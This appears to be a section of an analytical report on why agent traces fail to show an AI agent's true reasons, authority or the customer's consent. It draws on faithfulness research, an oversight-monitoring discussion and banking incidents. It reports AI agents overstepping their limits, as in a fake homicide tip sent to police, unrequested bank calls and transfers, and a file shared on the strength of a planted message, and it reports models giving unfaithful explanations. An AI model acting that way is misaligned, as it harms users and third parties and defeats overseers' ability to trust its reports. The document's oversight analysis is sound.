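The transcript leaves some doubt about which instruction Haiku broke. The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police* reports that Haiku's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for forbidden operations might have allowed the submission. A monitor that compared the message with earlier records would have been more likely to catch it, because Haiku had no source for its claim to have seen anyone.

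Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay was closer to eleven weeks. Anthropic took about ten weeks to discover the incident and another week or two to tell the police.

On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, describe this as a more active stance by the administration. A duty to notify can shorten only the delay after a company discovers an incident. For Anthropic's April breaches, the Medicare portal and the police tip, discovery took longer than notification.

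## What an intent-level trace cannot show

Even a complete and unaltered trace may leave a reviewer unsure why the agent acted, whether the requester had the right to ask, and what people outside the organisation had agreed to.

### A stated reason may not be the cause

After the breaches described in the previous section, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on its models' own statements about why they acted. Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it matches the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to read directly, so researchers usually look for behaviour that doesn't fit the text, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then say yes again when the rivers are swapped, giving a plausible argument each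 time. The arguments can't both be sound, so something else probably decided the answers. The study found that models trained to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

In a more controlled test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed reason in a trace is not a sign that it is the true one.

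Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which exploit a tendency to agree with people, and 35.5% for the type acknowledged least.

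The test involves exam questions, not tool calls, so an operator can't apply these rates to an agent. But the rates vary widely across models, so changing models may also change how reliable the stated reasons are.

Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgements, but final answers are also shorter and may simply leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a trace that stored only the agent's messages to its user would lose most of these acknowledgements.

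Unfaithful reasoning can still help a monitor. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning is useful as long as it tends to accompany the behaviour the monitor is looking for, even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports this, since the agents' reasoning was the main evidence of their goals.

Agents usually carry out the decision they announce. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em poker. When they had to write their decision on a separate, labelled line, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a move that contradicted it 0.7% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 1.8% of the time. A monitor that compares each tool call with the agent's announced decision will therefore rarely find a mismatch.

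The step from reasons to decision was less reliable. In a second test, Haiku also had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it would need for a call (matching the current bet) to be worthwhile, and the rule it was applying. In one case it estimated a 42% chance and needed 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if its estimate exceeded the required chance by more than five percentage points, but it called, saying its hand was only marginally strong. Such contradictions made up 218 of the 653 errors whose cause Wang could classify, and all but about 0.5% of them were in the cautious direction. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors.

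An auditor can look for the same kind of contradiction in a trace. The office agent might write that it may share files only when the manager asks, note that she asked for a summary, and share the price file anyway. If there is no contradiction, the auditor still can't tell whether the stated reason caused the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns models that control machines, distinguishes checking whether reasoning and action are consistent, which needs only a recorded trace, from establishing cause, which requires an intervention. For example, a researcher could replace a driving model's stated plan, "keep lane", with "turn right" and see whether the vehicle turns.

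A record can also be misleading on purpose, because whoever writes it may know that someone will read it.

One reply is to judge the agent by what it does, without reading its reasoning. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an evaluator that does this with ordinary code. It replays each run and checks whether the agent gathered the required evidence, used the right tool on the right target with exact arguments, and followed any required order. It also checks the receipt for each action and the resulting changes. The agent may take any valid route. For an account recovery assistant, the evaluator might require a confirmation from the registered address and then check which address is now on file.

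Checking a trace for required evidence depends on someone having defined that evidence in advance, which is feasible for an address change but much harder for "deal with this week's mail". The check also can't show whether the agent's decision depended on the evidence. *From Evidence to Action* altered the evidence in controlled tests and found that agents might retrieve relevant information and still act when the decisive part was missing. An assistant that changes an address after a proper confirmation might have changed it without one. The records of its successful runs would look the same either way, so the operator has to withhold the confirmation in a test and see what the assistant does.

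### An inferred purpose is one reading of the record

Some agents write no reasoning, so anyone who wants to know their purpose has to infer it. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024) designed Watson, the most developed attempt at this, for models that answer directly. They didn't want to make the agent explain itself as it worked, because the extra instruction could change its behaviour. In one study they cite, asking models to explain their reasoning lowered accuracy by up to 36% on tasks that rely on intuition or common sense.

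Watson works afterwards, in five steps:

1. A second agent, the surrogate, runs on the same model with the same settings. It receives the first agent's prompt and output.
2. The surrogate writes reasoning that could connect the two. Some models can fill in text between a given beginning and end. With other models, the surrogate reasons through the prompt afresh, and Watson keeps only the attempts that reach the same output.
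3. Watson hides one part of the prompt at a time and measures how much the model's probabilities for the output shift. A large shift means that the hidden part had a strong influence.
4. Another model compares each reconstruction with the most and least influential parts of the prompt, and rejects any that emphasise the wrong ones.
5. A further model summarises what the remaining reconstructions have in common.

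In the mailbox run, the third step could give the reviewer good evidence that the stranger's message influenced the call, if hiding the message made the file share much less likely. But suppose one reconstruction reads "The message tells me to share the file" and another reads "Dana is waiting for the prices, and the manager would want her to have them". Both emphasise the message, so both would probably pass the fourth step. The summary would then favour whichever version the surrogate wrote more often, which may not be the one that describes the original run.

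The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't offer. For the fill-in version, Rombaut and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the only OpenAI model that supported it. Hiding one part at a time may miss an influence that appears twice. If two messages asked for the price file, hiding either one might change little.

Rombaut and colleagues tested whether the reconstructions help people debug agents. In two cases, a coding agent had chosen the wrong file to repair. In the first, the reconstruction suggested that the agent was focusing on test files. A developer added a hint that the fix was not in any test file, and the agent then found the right file. In the second, none of the reconstructions mentioned a method named in the bug report. The developer told the agent to focus on that method, and it succeeded.

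These results are useful to a developer but weak evidence that the reconstructions were accurate. Both hints gave away part of the answer, so they would probably have helped whatever the agent's original reason was. On multiple-choice questions, a second model criticised the agent's answers and the agent tried again. With Watson's reconstructions, the critic raised the agent's accuracy on its first new attempt only slightly, from an average of 59.8% to 61.0% with the fill-in version and from 64.3% to 65.0% with the other.

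Two analyses of the same trace can differ even when neither tries to infer hidden thoughts. In the poker experiment, a program that searched Haiku's free text for its decision counted 26.4% of moves as contradicting that decision, while a program that read the labelled line counted 0.7%. The free text often mentioned several moves, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and the first program took the last phrase it recognised. It could also read only 51% of the replies, so the two figures cover different sets of decisions.

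Young had a similar experience with judging whether a model had acknowledged a hint. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The methods probably applied different criteria, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that the hint changed its answer. Wang and colleagues say any log analysis needs criteria for such judgments.

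Analysts can also agree on what an agent did and disagree about why. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in October that unvetted AI agents were getting into US bank accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes an agent that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes an agent that called a bank because it considered this a crucial step in its assigned task. If these are the same incident, CBS News makes the agent sound out of control and Tom's Hardware makes it sound overzealous. Both accounts could be correct, since an agent may consider a call necessary even when its user would have refused it.

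A reviewer can avoid some of these disputes by acting only on facts that every reading shares. In the mailbox run, no one requested the share, which is reason enough to revoke it. Repairing the agent, however, depends on why it created the share. If the agent took the message as an order, the developer should work on separating instructions from other text. If it thought the manager would approve, the developer should narrow what it may do on its own initiative. Someone has to test both explanations, for example by rerunning the agent with a message that mentions Dana's need but contains no instruction.

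### A good reason is not permission

Even if a reviewer knew the requester's purpose, the request could still come from someone without the authority to make it. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of Token Security, gives the example of a company with several support agents. Someone locked out of an administrator account submits a ticket urgently requesting a password reset. An intake agent copies the account number from the ticket and passes the job to an agent that resets passwords. Neither checks whether the sender may act on that account. The intake agent leaves the check to others, and the reset agent accepts the request because it came from inside the company.

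The stated purpose, to restore access to a locked account, may be sincere even if an employee typed a colleague's account number by mistake. An intent-level trace would record that purpose accurately at each step and show no conflict between the steps.

Apelblat recommends turning intent into an enforceable policy that lists the systems an agent may use, the actions it may take, what may trigger them, and when it must involve a person. Such a policy is more precise than an aim such as "automate support", but it would not stop the reset unless it also covered whose account the agent may change, because this agent's job is to reset passwords in response to tickets.

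Many agents also use credentials that don't identify the person who made the request. By Token Security's own count, 51% of external actions by the chatbots it studied used hard-coded credentials, which are fixed keys written into the agent's configuration.

The banks' difficulties show that "authorised" can have several meanings in one case. The examples below are invented.

| What the agent does | Customer gave it access | Bank allows this way in | Customer approved this action |
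|---|---|---|---|
| Reads balances through a connection the bank offers, at her request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logs in with her password and pays a bill she asked it to pay | Yes | No | Yes |
| Logs in with her password to review her spending, then moves her savings | Yes | No | No |
| Logs in with a password that a thief supplied | No | No | No |

Much of the public argument has been about two different questions, whether the customer authorised the agent and whether the bank permits its method of access. Responding to the Axios report, White House AI adviser David Sacks distinguished agents that act for users from rogue ones. He said most of the reported activity was by agents whose users had shared their credentials, which might break a bank's terms but was not a cyberattack. A banking industry source quoted in Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*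 likewise cautioned that such activity is not automatically unauthorised. Both comments concern the customer's authorisation. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* addresses the second question, pointing out that a customer's consent to a tool doesn't mean the bank permits its method of access.

The third column is the hardest to fill in. According to Realtid's Swedish report *Bankerna*, the marketing scholar Kacy Kim told Wired that consumers approve goals rather than every click. A customer who asks for a better rate on her savings may or may not expect the agent to open an account elsewhere, or she may not have thought about it.

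The reply to this limit is to check authority in the tool itself, where an agent can't override the check, even if it is confused or has a good explanation. Charles Schwab, a US brokerage and bank, is developing a connection that would let agents retrieve balances and do research but not move money. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that this restriction comes from Schwab's permissions, not from the protocol the agents use. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account.

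Each measure has a gap. An agent with read-only access can still pass balances to the wrong people, as happened when a chief executive's agent posted his finances to Slack. A person may approve payments without reading them. Customers who want an agent to pay bills may keep sharing their passwords, because a read-only connection can't make payments. A check in the tool can also fail, as Meta's apparently did during the Instagram takeovers.

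### The trace stops at the organisation's edge

When a personal agent logs in to a bank's website, the bank receives a password and a series of clicks, but not the customer's request. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* says that the bank's systems cannot distinguish such an agent from the customer, and that the agent has the same permissions as the customer, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail.

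Banks already recognise some agents. Schwab says that 10 to 20 times a week it blocks attempts by unauthorised agents to move client money. It is harder to establish whose wishes an agent is following. According to Mother Jones, a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell agents apart and to know whether an agent is acting for a customer or has gone rogue.

The scale of the problem is uncertain. Schwab's figure covers only attempts the company noticed. Morgan Stanley says it has observed no unauthorised agent activity, and the October reports did not confirm that any customer had lost money.

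Tom's Hardware offers a hypothetical case that shows how the evidence would be divided. A customer asks her agent to buy something with a card that has reached its limit. The agent logs in to her bank and moves money from another account to cover the purchase. The records might look like this:

| Question | Bank's record | Agent provider's record |
|---|---|---|
| Who logged in? | The customer | The agent, with her password |
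| What did she ask for? | Not recorded | "Buy this with my card" |
| What happened to the money? | Transfer from savings completed | The bank's page showed that the transfer had succeeded |
| Did she agree to use her savings? | Not recorded | Not recorded |

An investigator with only the bank's record would see an ordinary transfer. With both records, they could tell that an agent made the transfer and that the customer didn't mention it in her request. The last row would still be empty, and only the customer could fill it in.

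Several banks have responded by deciding in advance who bears the loss. Under terms that Wells Fargo introduced for 24 November, the bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even if the agent exceeds its mandate, and accepts no duty to check the agent's authority. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi holds customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called the result a "liability transfer", as quoted in More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*.

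These terms determine who pays, as far as the law allows, but they don't establish what happened. They also make the trace more important to the customer, who may have no copy of it. According to Realtid, Wells Fargo requires customers to withdraw an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did so and produce it on request. The bank's spokesperson said customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when it happens. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop but it carried on. The customer's best evidence would be the provider's record of when the command reached the model.

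Signed agent identity would give the bank more information. In schemes such as Web Bot Auth, the agent's provider signs each request with a secret key, and the bank can verify the signature without knowing the key. Meta, whose Muse assistant helped prompt the banks' restrictions, says it is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal when a personal agent is acting for a customer.

Figures from Oscilar, a company that sells fraud detection to financial institutions, suggest how many agents might identify themselves voluntarily. Help Net Security's *Oscilar Agentic Intelligence brings AI agent detection to real-time risk decisions* reports that the company detected 198,538 agent sessions on financial, payment and business software platforms between 1 September and 22 October 2026. Of these, 13% reached payment pages, and 15%, or about 30,000, carried no identifying header or signature. Oscilar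 published the count to launch a product that detects agents, and the announcement gives no error rate. The 15% may well be too low, because Oscilar could count only the unidentified agents that it detected.

The other 85% had not necessarily proved who they were, because Oscilar's figure combines signatures, which require a key, with headers, which any program can copy.

A valid signature identifies the software but doesn't show what the customer asked for or whether someone has hijacked the agent. It may not show that the agent was in control, either. Oscilar found that people and agents handed control to each other in about one in nine of the interactive sessions it classified, and in one in four with a leading agent that works inside the browser. A missing signature is also hard to interpret, because it could mean an attacker, an older agent or the customer herself.

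A better arrangement would attach permissions to the agent's identity. National Law Review suggests that banks consider offering access through tokens, with separate permissions and limits for each agent. A customer could then tell her bank that one named agent may pay her electricity bill, up to $100 a month. The bank would have its own record of the permission and could cancel it immediately, so nobody would have to prove later when she withdrew it. The bank could ask her in its own app to approve anything else, so its evidence of her approval wouldn't depend on the agent or its provider.

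Banks and agent providers would have to agree on such a system, and their interests conflict. Agents could move customers' money from accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%, which by one estimate could cost banks $47 billion a year. Banks therefore have a financial reason, as well as a security one, to keep agents out. US rules on who may access account data and whether banks may charge for it are also unsettled.

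Tokens would also leave some misuse undetected. If a planted message persuaded the agent to pay a fake $90 electricity bill, the bank would see a signed request from a permitted agent, within its limit and for an approved purpose. The planted message would appear only in the provider's trace.
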